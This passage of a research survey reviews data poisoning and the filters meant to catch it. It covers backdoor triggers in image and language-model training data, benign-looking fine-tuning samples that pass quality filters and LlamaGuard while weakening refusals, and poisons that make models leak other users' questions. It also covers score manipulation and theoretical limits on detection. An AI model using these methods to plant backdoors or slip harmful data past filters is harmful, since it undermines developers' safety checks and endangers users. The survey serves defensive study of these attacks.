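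Thirty trusted examples are not always enough to catch a poison, because the gap between clean and poisoned scores shrinks as the share of bad data falls. In the simple case above, with a clean trusted set and poison at d = 3, the gap is about 0.4 when a fifth of the data is bad. If similarities to single trusted images vary by 0.1, as assumed earlier, averaging over 30 images leaves an error of about 0.02, much smaller than the gap. When only 0.1% of the data is bad, the gap is 0.002, and it takes about 2,500 trusted images just to bring the error down to that size.

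### Noise in the trusted set

Even a trusted set that is free of poison can be noisy, for example because its owner blurred the data to protect privacy. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of the trusted examples and recalculated KNN-Shapley values for the same training data. The values moved towards zero, their average and spread fell, and fewer were positive. This happened on artificial data and on real datasets, including credit-card records and newsgroup posts.

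Noise changes which training examples are closest to each trusted one. Near the boundary between two classes, the neighbours' labels become mixed, so a training example gains credit from one trusted example and loses it through another. Far from a boundary, most neighbours still have the right label, but the credit spreads differently and fewer examples end up with a positive total.

Compression alone doesn't harm a filter that removes a fixed share of the data, because such a filter uses only the order of the values. But it matters to a buyer who pays in proportion to value or rejects everything below zero. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that treats trusted examples near a boundary separately from the rest. It stretches the scores from each group back to their original spread, then shifts the totals until the share of positive values matches the original. But the original spread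 and share come from the clean trusted set, and a developer who had that set wouldn't need the correction. The experiments also used random noise, so they don't show what an attacker could do by choosing the noise.

### Sellers who raise their own scores

An undeserved high score can lead a buyer to overpay for data that is useless but harmless, or it can get harmful data past a filter. Most studies of manipulated scores show only the overpayment.

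The simplest way for an owner to inflate their total value is to submit copies of an image. In the earlier KNN-Shapley example, a frog, a cat and another frog, ordered from nearest to farthest from a trusted frog, had values of 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. If the owner of the farthest frog submits it twice, each copy gets 1/4, so the owner's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With ten copies, the total reaches 5/6 and the nearest frog's value falls from 5/6 to 7/12, even though the nearest frog alone still decides the classifier's answer. KAIROS penalises copies for resembling each other, but with ten copies among 10,000 images, the penalty lowers each copy's score by less than 0.001.

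A buyer can remove near-duplicates before scoring, or pay for the dataset as a whole, since padding it with copies hardly changes its total distance from the trusted set. Zhu and colleagues also cite a method built to withstand copying, which values a dataset by the volume its features cover. This method can't act as a filter because it doesn't value individual examples.

Sellers who never hand over their data can lie about it. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its data private. To calculate Shapley values, the server asks them to retrain the model on many subsets of the data, but it can't see what they actually use. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a participant can exploit this to inflate its own Shapley value, which is a weighted sum of the accuracies of all these models.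 The weight is positive when the participant supplies a larger share of the subset than of the full dataset, and negative when it supplies a smaller share. The participant therefore uses better data than it reported when the weight is positive, and worse data when it is negative.

This raised the attacker's Shapley value by up to 210%. The attacker's leave-one-out score, which removes one block of a participant's data at a time and adds up how much worse the model gets, rose by up to four orders of magnitude. The final model already exists when the valuation starts, so the lie affects only the payments and any later choice of whose data to use. Zheng and colleagues propose a different measure, Truth-Shapley, under which honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. LAVA and KAIROS don't retrain on subsets, so this lie wouldn't work on them.

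A seller can also exploit scores that reward unusual data. An example's memorisation score is the chance that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. Some researchers treat a high score as a sign of value, because rare examples can teach a model something it can't learn from other examples. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers a seller who can alter only their own images and knows neither the scoring method nor the other data. The seller applies a fixed mathematical transformation that makes the images look strange, and leaves their labels unchanged.

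With ten altered CIFAR-10 images, the average memorisation score rose from 0.23 to about 0.66 on one type of network. With 1,000 it rose only to about 0.32, since the strange images were less rare. Test accuracy didn't fall significantly, so the buyer mainly loses money. An alternative that changed each image as little as possible had almost no effect on the scores used as faster substitutes for memorisation. The strange images are the opposite of a clean-looking poison, and a filter like LAVA would probably reject them because they lie far from the trusted ones.

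The theory of Do and colleagues implies that the remedy is a training method with a stability guarantee, which limits how much one example can change the result. But the limit also applies to examples from honest sellers. If adding one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10%, no example can have a memorisation score above 0.1, however valuable it is.

The person who calculates the scores may also be dishonest. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies influence functions, which use a trained model's gradients to estimate how much each training example affected the model's loss on test data. The attacker in the paper trains the model and colludes with a seller. The attacker leaves the data alone and calculates influence correctly, but looks for a slightly different model in which the seller's example ranks near the top.

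On three image datasets, this put a randomly chosen example in first place 64% to 88% of the time, while lowering accuracy by at most three percentage points. Simply giving the example more weight in training never put it first. The attack works because many models are about equally accurate but owe their accuracy to different examples. All the models were linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network, so the results may not hold for networks trained in full. Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences but didn't test them. The trainer could supply a cryptographic proof of honest training, or an auditor could check whether the model minimises its training loss, as an honestly trained one should.

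### Getting harmful data past the filter

A seller who wants to do harm needs an image that gets a good score and still works as poison, and these goals can conflict. Of these experiments, only the adaptive attacks on Meta-Sift measure both. Disguising the Narcissus images raised their weights but mostly stopped them from working as a backdoor.

A dishonest scorer doesn't face this conflict, because they don't change the data. Yadav and colleagues' method could presumably raise the rank of a poisoned example as easily as that of a harmless one, though they didn't try it. They did show that false scores alone can do harm. Some developers use influence scores to reweight training examples so that the next model treats groups of people more equally. Multiplying all the first model's parameters by a constant leaves its answers unchanged but alters its confidence and therefore the influence scores.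 Models trained with the resulting example weights were about as accurate as before, but the gap between groups in how often they received a favourable prediction grew by up to 16 percentage points.

LAVA's scores don't depend on the final model, but someone has to choose the feature extractor and the trusted set. A dishonest scorer could pick an extractor that ignores the pattern in a colluding seller's images, so the poison would score like clean data. Buyers could check for this if the scorer published the extractor and the trusted set, but a seller could use the same information to design a poison that passes.

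## Quality filters for language-model training data

Developers of language models routinely score training text and discard the lowest-scoring text, mainly to improve the model. They often screen for harmful content separately. A poisoned text can affect the model only if it scores well enough to stay in the training set.

Clean-looking poison also takes a different form in language-model data. The examples used to train a model as a chat assistant pair instructions with responses, so they have no class label to check. A poisoned example looks clean if the instruction is harmless and the response fits it.

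### How text filters measure quality

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, describe the common filters, which fall into four types:

| Filter | What it measures | Does it compare text with a trusted set? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface rules | Length, punctuation, repetition, share of symbols, standard page text | No |
| Perplexity | How well a language model predicts the text | Indirectly, through the text that model learned from |
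| Resemblance to a reference corpus | How closely the text matches a chosen collection | Yes |
| Ratings by a language model | Writing quality, educational value and similar properties | No, the standard is in the rater's instructions |

Perplexity has a simple formula:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per word)

If a model gives every word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Now suppose an attacker adds one very rare trigger word, with a probability of 1/100,000. In a sentence of 20 words, the perplexity rises from 10 to 15.5, which a filter could notice. In a document of 400 words, it rises only to 10.2. (This ignores the effect of the rare word on the words after it.)

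Some text filters use a reference corpus the way LAVA uses trusted images. KAIROS is one of these filters, and it did well on news articles rewritten in an unusual style.

A language model can rate text without a reference corpus. Because running a large model on a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, developers may train a smaller one to imitate its ratings.

### Harmful fine-tuning data under quality selection

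Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful requests with compliant answers can undo this. Even some harmless-looking examples weaken a model's refusals. Unlike a backdoor, this damage doesn't need a trigger.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether a quality filter would remove poisoned data that looks clean. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 1,900 benign ones from Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses written by people. A small language model called DataMan rated the samples, and the researchers dropped those with the lowest ratings.

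One set of poisons was openly harmful. The others consisted of clean, unaltered Dolly samples that two existing methods, Bi-Anchor and Self-Inf-N, had picked out as likely to weaken safety. The table shows how many of the 100 poisons survived. Some rows differ by the model the researchers planned to fine-tune (Llama 2, Llama 3 or Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters).

| Poisons | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | 70% dropped | 90% dropped |
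|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bi-Anchor, Llama 2 and 3 | 95 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Bi-Anchor, Qwen2 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Self-Inf-N, Llama 2 and 3 | 98 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 39 |
| Self-Inf-N, Qwen2 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 12 |
| Expected from random removal | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

The filter was good at finding openly harmful samples. Dropping 10% of the data removed 200 samples, 70 of which were poisons, compared with ten for random removal. But the filter did worse than random removal on most of the benign-looking sets. Dropping 90% of the data left about a third of those poisons in place, over three times as many as random removal would have left.

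The exact numbers may partly depend on how the filter breaks ties. DataMan's overall ratings go up to 5, and most samples that survived 90% filtering were rated at least 4. With so few possible ratings, a cutoff often falls among samples with the same rating. This might explain why the number of surviving poisons stays flat between 30% and 70% filtering and then drops sharply.

A separate check for harmful content would also have missed the benign-looking samples. In the sets that Li, Chen and colleagues checked, LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful samples and none of the benign-looking ones.

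### How much harm the surviving samples did

Li, Chen and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model with 330 harmful requests, and another language model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the average score with no filtering and after dropping 90% of the data.

| Training data | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.69 |
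| Benign samples only | 2.25 → 1.65 | 2.74 → 1.73 | 2.20 → 1.69 |
| With openly harmful samples | 4.42 → 1.87 | 4.64 → 1.69 | 4.36 → 1.69 |
| With Bi-Anchor samples | 2.35 → 1.89 | 3.03 → 1.94 | 2.53 → 1.71 |
| With Self-Inf-N samples | 2.51 → 2.05 | 2.74 → 1.67 | 2.38 → 1.70 |

After 90% filtering, the benign-looking poisons raised the score by at most 0.4 compared with benign data alone. This may overstate their effect, because the score can rise even when no poison remains in the final dataset. In the Llama 2 test with openly harmful samples, the filter removed every poison, and the score was still 0.22 higher than with benign data alone.

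Even without filtering, the benign-looking poisons had little effect, adding at most about 0.3 to the score. Fine-tuning on the 1,900 benign samples alone did more damage, raising Llama 2's score from 1.13 to 2.25. The poisons were much more harmful when used alone for training, giving Llama 2 scores of 3.08 and 3.46.

Openly harmful samples were dangerous in much smaller numbers. The 70% filtering removed 94% of them, but the six that remained among 600 samples still did considerable harm. Llama 3's score was 3.07, compared with 2.22 for benign data filtered the same way. The effect was weaker on the other two models.

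### Why harmful data can score well

Li, Chen and colleagues first attribute the filter's failure to an overlap in quality scores between benign-looking poisoned samples and ordinary benign data. Any cutoff strict enough to remove the poisoned samples also removed many benign ones. Openly harmful samples mostly had low scores, so a filter could drop them without losing much else.

They also prove a general bound. If turning a clean text into a poison changes its score by at most δ, then for any cutoff τ,

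share of poisons scoring at least τ ≥ share of clean texts scoring at least τ + δ

Suppose poisoning lowers a text's rating by at most one point, and 40% of clean texts have a rating of 5. Then at least 40% of the poisoned texts pass a cutoff of 4. This bound holds for any scoring method, including one based on a trusted set, but it assumes the attacker can keep the score nearly unchanged, which is the hard part of the attack. The bound doesn't directly cover the Dolly samples, because the attacker selected them instead of altering them.

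Overlap explains why samples pass the filter but not why they weaken safety. To investigate this, Li, Chen and colleagues compared the gradient of each training step with the gradient of a "safety loss", which is low when the model behaves safely. If the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees, a small step that helps the model fit the training data makes it less safe, by the same approximation that gradient matching uses. The angle was mostly above 90 degrees during training on high-quality samples that had passed the filter.

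Many small steps can add up, although the approximation gets worse as the model changes. Li, Chen and colleagues account for this with a second bound:

total rise in safety loss ≥ sum of (learning rate × conflict) − (β/2) × sum of (learning rate × size of training gradient)²

The conflict at each step is the approximate rise in safety loss divided by the learning rate, and β limits how fast the safety gradient can change. The bound guarantees that safety declines only if the first sum is larger than the second term, which can't be determined from the angle alone.

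They also compared gradients layer by layer, using the average gradients of a set of harmful samples and a set of safe ones as reference points. In the lower and middle layers, some high-quality samples had gradients like those of openly harmful data. In the upper layers, the gradients of harmful and benign samples were largely separate.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. Harmful and benign gradients partly overlap in the lower layers, so we can infer little about a particular sample from a resemblance there. Fine-tuning on benign data without filtering also made all three models less safe, so conflict with safety may be a common side effect of fine-tuning rather than a property specific to the samples that pass the filter.

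### Losing the benign data that dilutes the poison

Filtering also removes benign samples, which can raise the poison's share of the remaining data. Dropping 90% of the 2,000 samples leaves 200. If 32 of those are poisons, the poison's share has risen from 5% to 16%, and if 39 are, it has risen to almost 20%. Li, Chen and colleagues saw this even with openly harmful data, when a filter called Superfiltering removed benign samples faster than harmful ones on one dataset.

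Diluting the poison with benign data seems to help. In a separate test, harm scores fell as the researchers added more benign data, up to 2,900 samples, although the benefit levelled off. In the strongest version of their own optimised attack, over 90% of the samples survived 90% filtering, and harm scores were between 3.30 and 4.01.

### Anomaly detectors on crowdsourced data

Some companies fine-tune models on conversations contributed by users, so an attacker can easily submit poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a contributor who wants the finished model to leak questions that other people contributed. The poisoned samples contain no harmful content and fit the subject of the dataset.

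They mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 benign records from a collection of mathematics problems, then tried to find the poisons in two ways:

- **Anomaly detectors** learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. Furukawa and Oprea tried three, called CVDD, DATE and SIK, and set each to flag 2% of the records.
- **A language-model judge** read each instruction and response and assessed whether the pair was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy.

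Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are poisons) with the detection rate, or recall. It is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0.

| Method | Text examined | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Instructions and responses | 13.6% | 14.3% | 0.139 |
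| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | Instructions and responses | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |

The other five combinations of detector and text found no poison. The judge did no better than chance, since 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisons, compared with about 2% of all records.

CVDD's best result is better than its F1 score suggests. By flagging 2% of the records, CVDD found 19 times as many poisons as random flagging would. But it missed about 60 of the 100, and the attack doesn't need that many. With 50 poisons, one model reproduced 8.8% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison. Using 100 poisons didn't increase that percentage further.

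DATE's 40% detection rate comes from very few cases. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors. Judging by the figures, this left only about five distinct poisoned instructions, and DATE found two of them. If so, a simple search for repeated instructions might have worked better than any of these methods, unless ordinary contributors also repeat themselves.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poison that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although one was only a control that removed a random tenth of the data.

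### How much poison a filter can afford to miss

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples for a large language model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned samples created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

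The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how many poisoned samples the attacker needed.

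Souly and colleagues don't test any filters in their main experiments, but their result allows a rough estimate of how good one would have to be. If an attacker injects N documents and the filter must leave at most m,

required detection rate = 1 − m/N

The attack starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the table gives a cautious estimate that leaves 100 and an optimistic one that leaves 249. The numbers of injected documents are assumptions.

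| Documents injected (assumed) | Detection rate needed, cautious | Detection rate needed, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.75% |

The calculation rests on several further assumptions:

- Clean-looking poisons need about as many documents as the gibberish did. They might need more, because each one probably has a weaker effect, and other planted behaviours may have different thresholds.
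- The documents that the filter misses are as effective as those it catches. If the strongest poisons are also the most unusual, the filter does more good than the table suggests.
- The threshold stays the same for models with more than 13 billion parameters, and after the filter has removed clean text.

By the same formula, a filter multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs by 1/(1 − detection rate). CVDD's 39% detection rate would raise that number from 250 to about 410. Dropping 90% of the data at random would raise it to 2,500. If a quality filter dropped 90% of the data but let through 32% to 39% of the poisons, as DataMan did in most of the tests on benign-looking samples, the attacker would need only about 640 to 780.

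Draganov and colleagues found that their poison's success depended on its share of the data, so the count doesn't matter more than the share for every attack. A filter that cuts 100 poisoned samples to 32 while raising their share from 5% to 16% therefore helps if success depends on the count but hurts if it depends on the share. The harm scores for the Bi-Anchor samples don't show which matters more. After 90% filtering, the extra harm from these samples, compared with benign data alone, rose on Llama 2 but fell on Llama 3 and Qwen2.

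### Unlearnable text

Unlearnable examples are harder to make from text than from images. An image's colour values can all change slightly, but a word either changes or stays the same. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) notes that the changes must also keep the text readable and preserve its meaning.

The first methods adapted the idea of error-minimising noise. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) searches for word changes that reduce a model's training loss, then extracts simple patterns from the results, such as words that hint at the label. RegText, the method in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024), needs no model. It finds rare words strongly associated with one label and inserts them at random positions in texts with that label. A version of the language model Mistral classified 94.7% of film reviews correctly before fine-tuning, 97.0% after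 fine-tuning on clean reviews and 74.0% after fine-tuning on altered ones.

The altered text stays close to the original by ordinary measures. The inserted words caused new grammatical errors in only 3% to 4% of cases. But Java and colleagues used just one inserted word per label for film reviews, so the same rare word appears in thousands of reviews. A filter that compares word frequencies with those in a reference corpus should be able to find it.

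A newer method, *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), would probably be much harder to filter. It trains a language model to rewrite questions so that other models get worse when fine-tuned on them. The training rewards damage to those models but penalises rewrites that change the meaning or have a much higher perplexity than the original. TextCloak is unusual among the poisons described so far because its objective includes perplexity, a common quality score.

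The table shows averages over six datasets. Accuracy is for the language model Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, and perplexity is measured with an older model, GPT-2.

| Training text | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.4% | 17.8 |
| RegText | 67.6% | 20.2 |
| *Make Text Unlearnable* | 67.5% | 21.9 |
| TextCloak | 51.7% | 11.4 |

The model's accuracy was 58.3% without any fine-tuning, so training on the TextCloak data made it less accurate. The older methods hardly worked on these tasks, perhaps because they were designed for classification.

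TextCloak's questions have lower perplexity than the clean originals, so a filter that drops high-perplexity text would remove the originals first. A filter could also drop text with unusually low perplexity, but that would remove a lot of harmless machine-written text. When the same language model paraphrased the questions before any training to make them harmful, their perplexity was even lower.

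Ratings by a language model might not help either. Three people and three language models scored samples of the rewritten questions from 1 to 3. The rewritten questions averaged 2.94 for fluency, compared with 2.93 for clean text, and 2.82 for stealth, compared with 2.92.

These results suggest that TextCloak would pass many quality filters, but no known study has run unlearnable text through one. Zhao and colleagues instead tested paraphrasing, removing punctuation, adversarial training and mixing in clean data. Java and colleagues tested random word changes and adding clean examples to the model's input at test time. No one seems to have tested LAVA or KAIROS on unlearnable text either.

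Missing these examples could matter more than missing unlearnable images, which do little damage when the developer also has enough clean data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 science questions, 200 of them altered, and its accuracy was 41%, compared with 91% when all the questions were clean. Mixing in clean copies of the same questions gave only slightly higher accuracy, 49%. These datasets are tiny for language-model training, so it isn't clear whether altering a fifth of a much larger dataset would do as much damage.

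## What any filter can and cannot guarantee

None of the filters described so far catches every poison that looks clean. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a cleverer filter wouldn't be enough to change this. In their view, a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the data, and a developer can't tell from the dataset that it was planted without already knowing something about what clean data look like.

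### Hats on cats

Suppose a collection of animal photographs includes 5,000 cats, 50 of them wearing hats, and no other animal wears one. A model trained on the collection may treat a hat as evidence for "cat", in which case adding a hat to a picture of a dog pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The hats could be there because some owners dress up their cats, or because an attacker wanted a trigger. If the images are the same in both cases, a filter that uses only the images must give the same result in both, so it will either remove harmless pictures in the first case or keep the attacker's pictures in the second.

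Khaddaj and colleagues carried out this attack by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to pictures of other classes then shifted the trained model's predictions towards "cat". They also give examples of triggers that exist without an attack. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer".

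Khaddaj and colleagues call triggers "fundamentally indistinguishable" from natural features, but they support this with examples rather than a proof. The argument is sound for any pattern that could plausibly occur naturally, but weaker for a faint checkerboard in 20 unrelated photographs, which would be hard to explain as an accident. Even the pasted hats may show signs of editing, and they acknowledge that more careful editing would make the pictures look more natural.

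The developer also doesn't always need to know where a pattern came from. If a model mistakes a dog in a hat for a cat, adding pictures of dogs in hats to the training data would help whether an attacker planted the pattern or it occurred naturally.

The argument seems to extend to unlearnable examples. If one camera took all the frog pictures, its faint sensor noise could predict the label "frog" much as an attacker's class-wise pattern does.

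Robust statistics, the study of learning from partly corrupted data, offers guarantees that depend on assumptions about the clean data, for instance that they roughly follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

### What existing defences assume

If detection is impossible without assumptions, every working defence must make some. Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds:

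| Assumption | Example of a defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images separate in a network's features | Spectral signatures | The attacker makes the features overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned images don't help the model on clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | Correctly labelled poisons may help |
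| Many clean images share each useful feature | Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | Some useful features appear in only a few images |

LAVA and KAIROS belong mostly in the first row, with the trusted set defining what is clean.

The method in the last row gives a guarantee against clean-label poisons. Suppose a developer splits CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. If an attacker alters 25 images, at most 25 models have trained on one, so an answer that leads by more than 50 votes can't change. This holds whatever the altered images look like and whether or not their labels are correct. But each model trains on only 200 images, so it will be a poor classifier. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods lose a lot of accuracy and give guarantees only against very few poisons.

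### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a hat. To measure its strength, they train many models on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the models' average margin on images with the feature when k other such images were in the training data. The margin is the model's score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other label. Then

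strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by at least some gap δ, than every other feature shared by equally many images. Strengths are compared at the number of poisoned images that a random subset of the data typically contains.

They justify assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature by what a backdoor has to do. A model trained without poisons should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, and a model trained with all the poisons should give them that label, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, and a defence would have no reason to remove the attacker's first.

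The steep rise may not occur where they measure it, though. In one dirty-label experiment with 5% poison, a random half of the data already contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The assumption held again when they trained each model on 30% of the data. The justification is also weaker for clean-label poisoning, because a model can classify a stamped bird as a bird without having seen any poison.

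The detector works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10.
2. For each image, fit a formula that predicts the models' margin on it by adding up one weight for every training image included. The weight estimates how much that training image helps.
3. Search for a group of images that help each other much more than other images help them. The search starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this improves the result. It runs 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
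4. Remove the 10% of images that turn up most often in the resulting groups.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best possible group is exactly the set of poisoned images if δ is large enough compared with the error of the formulas in step 2. This is hard to use as a practical guarantee because the condition contains an unspecified constant and the search in step 3 may not find the best group. "Every other feature" is also a very broad category. If the attacker poisons 750 images, the category includes a feature that covers 749 of them and one clean image, and that feature would be only about 0.3% weaker than the trigger. In a footnote, Khaddaj and colleagues suggest counting only a restricted class of valid features, but they don't define this class.

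The experiments are more encouraging. The table shows how accurately models classified triggered test images in the four clean-label experiments. Two used the full method from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, which makes each image's content harder to recognise before adding the trigger. The other two added only the trigger.

| Attack | Poison | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest-feature detector |
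|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content made harder | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Content made harder | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Trigger only | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Trigger only | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The older methods did slightly better on the first attack, and they lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point, compared with two to three points for the new detector. But the new detector was the only one of five methods that kept accuracy on triggered images above 83% in all eight experiments, including four with dirty labels.

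The smallest attack used 750 poisoned images, 30 times as many as *Narcissus* needs. Each image must contribute a lot to a backdoor that works with only 25, so the assumption might hold for *Narcissus* too. But a small group of nearly identical clean photographs could look just as strong as the backdoor, and few developers could afford to train 100,000 models to check one dataset.

### Models with no room for a backdoor

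Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. Their learner chooses from a set of two-class classifiers, picking one with the fewest training errors. One classifier in the set, the true labeller, is always right. The attacker stamps examples of one class with a trigger that doesn't change their true label, then adds them to the training data with the wrong label.

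They define the *memorisation capacity* as the largest number k of separate input sets such that, for every way of labelling the sets, the learner has a classifier that gives those labels and still agrees with the true labeller on clean data with probability 1. It measures how many arbitrary extra rules a model can store without making mistakes on ordinary inputs.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those the attacker gets by adding the trigger to every example of a class. An attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least one, and the number of poisoned examples it needs doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed by this definition.

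The frog and truck example can be adapted to show both cases. A linear classifier computes

score = real feature + b × second feature

where the real feature is +1 for frogs and −1 for trucks, and a positive score means "frog". Suppose the second feature is always 0 in clean images, and the attacker's trigger sets it to 1. With b = 2, a stamped truck scores +1 and becomes a "frog", while no clean image changes its score. There is room for a backdoor because clean images leave the second feature unused. In general, if clean data occupy only s of the d dimensions available to a linear classifier, the capacity is at least d − s.

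Suppose both features vary continuously and clean images fill the whole region of possible values, right up to the boundary between the classes. Any change in the boundary's direction then misclassifies some clean images. The capacity is zero, so a backdoor would show up as errors on clean data.

Photographs are much closer to the first case, because they make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations and large neural networks can store many extra rules. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger for a linear classifier. Their result on the number of poisons also fits what Souly and colleagues later found, that the number needed hardly grows as a language model and its training data get larger.

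Manoj and Blum treat clean-label attacks as a separate line of work, and only half of this result applies to them. If no available classifier has the backdoor and also classifies all clean data correctly, then no poison can produce one, whatever its labels. But spare capacity doesn't guarantee that a clean-label attack works. The true labeller classifies a frog image stamped with the trigger as a frog, which matches its clean label, so the learner can fit every poisoned example without a backdoor. Whether it learns one depends on which of the classifiers that fit the data training produces, which is why clean-label attackers make the image content harder to classify or the trigger stronger.

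### Filtering and robust learning

A developer might hope to avoid filtering by finding a training method that ignores backdoors. Manoj and Blum show that, in their setting, this is nearly the same problem. They compare two tasks:

- **Backdoor filtering** means removing enough poisons that adversarial training on the remaining data gives a classifier that no trigger from a known set can fool.
- **Robust generalisation** means producing such a classifier by any method.

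A solution to the first gives a solution to the second if poisons make up at most a third of the data. The reverse holds if they make up at most a sixth and the robust method can tolerate twice the actual share of poison. Both results assume that the developer knows the set of possible triggers, has enough clean data, and can minimise the worst-case error over all those triggers. That minimisation can be computationally infeasible.

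A robust classifier can serve as a filter when poisoned images have wrong labels. If a stamped image of a truck is labelled "frog", the classifier still recognises a truck, and the mismatch exposes the poison. When poisoned images have correct labels, there is no mismatch, so the developer could have a perfectly robust classifier and still not know which images the attacker altered.

The developer may not need to know, however. A correctly labelled frog with a trigger isn't an error in this framework, so a method that minimised the worst-case error over all triggers could safely train on it. In practice, adversarial training of a deep network only approximates this, and it protects against the triggers the developer planned for. An attacker can also put a faint trigger in the training images and use a much stronger one later, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* showed.

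Manoj and Blum also propose using adversarial training to detect poisoning. If the training can't reach a low error, they say the developer should reject the dataset as corrupted. In their test on handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poison. This check might miss correctly labelled poisons, since the true labelling function can fit them.

### Limiting the damage

A filter could also be useful without finding every poison, if whatever it misses can't do much harm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate such a limit for a filter that keeps only the examples inside a fixed region, for instance those within a certain distance of the centre of their class. For any choice of model,

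worst-case test loss ≲ (that model's loss on clean data) + e × (its largest loss on any example inside the region)

Here e is the number of added poisons divided by the number of clean examples. If some model has a clean loss of 0.1 and a loss of at most 4 anywhere inside the region, 3% poison (e = 0.03) can raise the trained model's loss to at most about 0.22, because training picks the model with the lowest total loss, which can't exceed this model's total loss. The developer can use whichever model gives the smallest limit.

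The limit is approximate. It assumes that the loss on training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested it on two-class linear classifiers, first using an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. With e at 30%, they could certify an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens, and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. But on IMDB film reviews, only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features in reviews, which give an attacker more room inside the region.

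A trusted set can help with this kind of filter because an attacker can't move centres computed from trusted examples. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%, because the poison could move the centres. However, centres computed from a few trusted examples are less accurate than the ideal ones.

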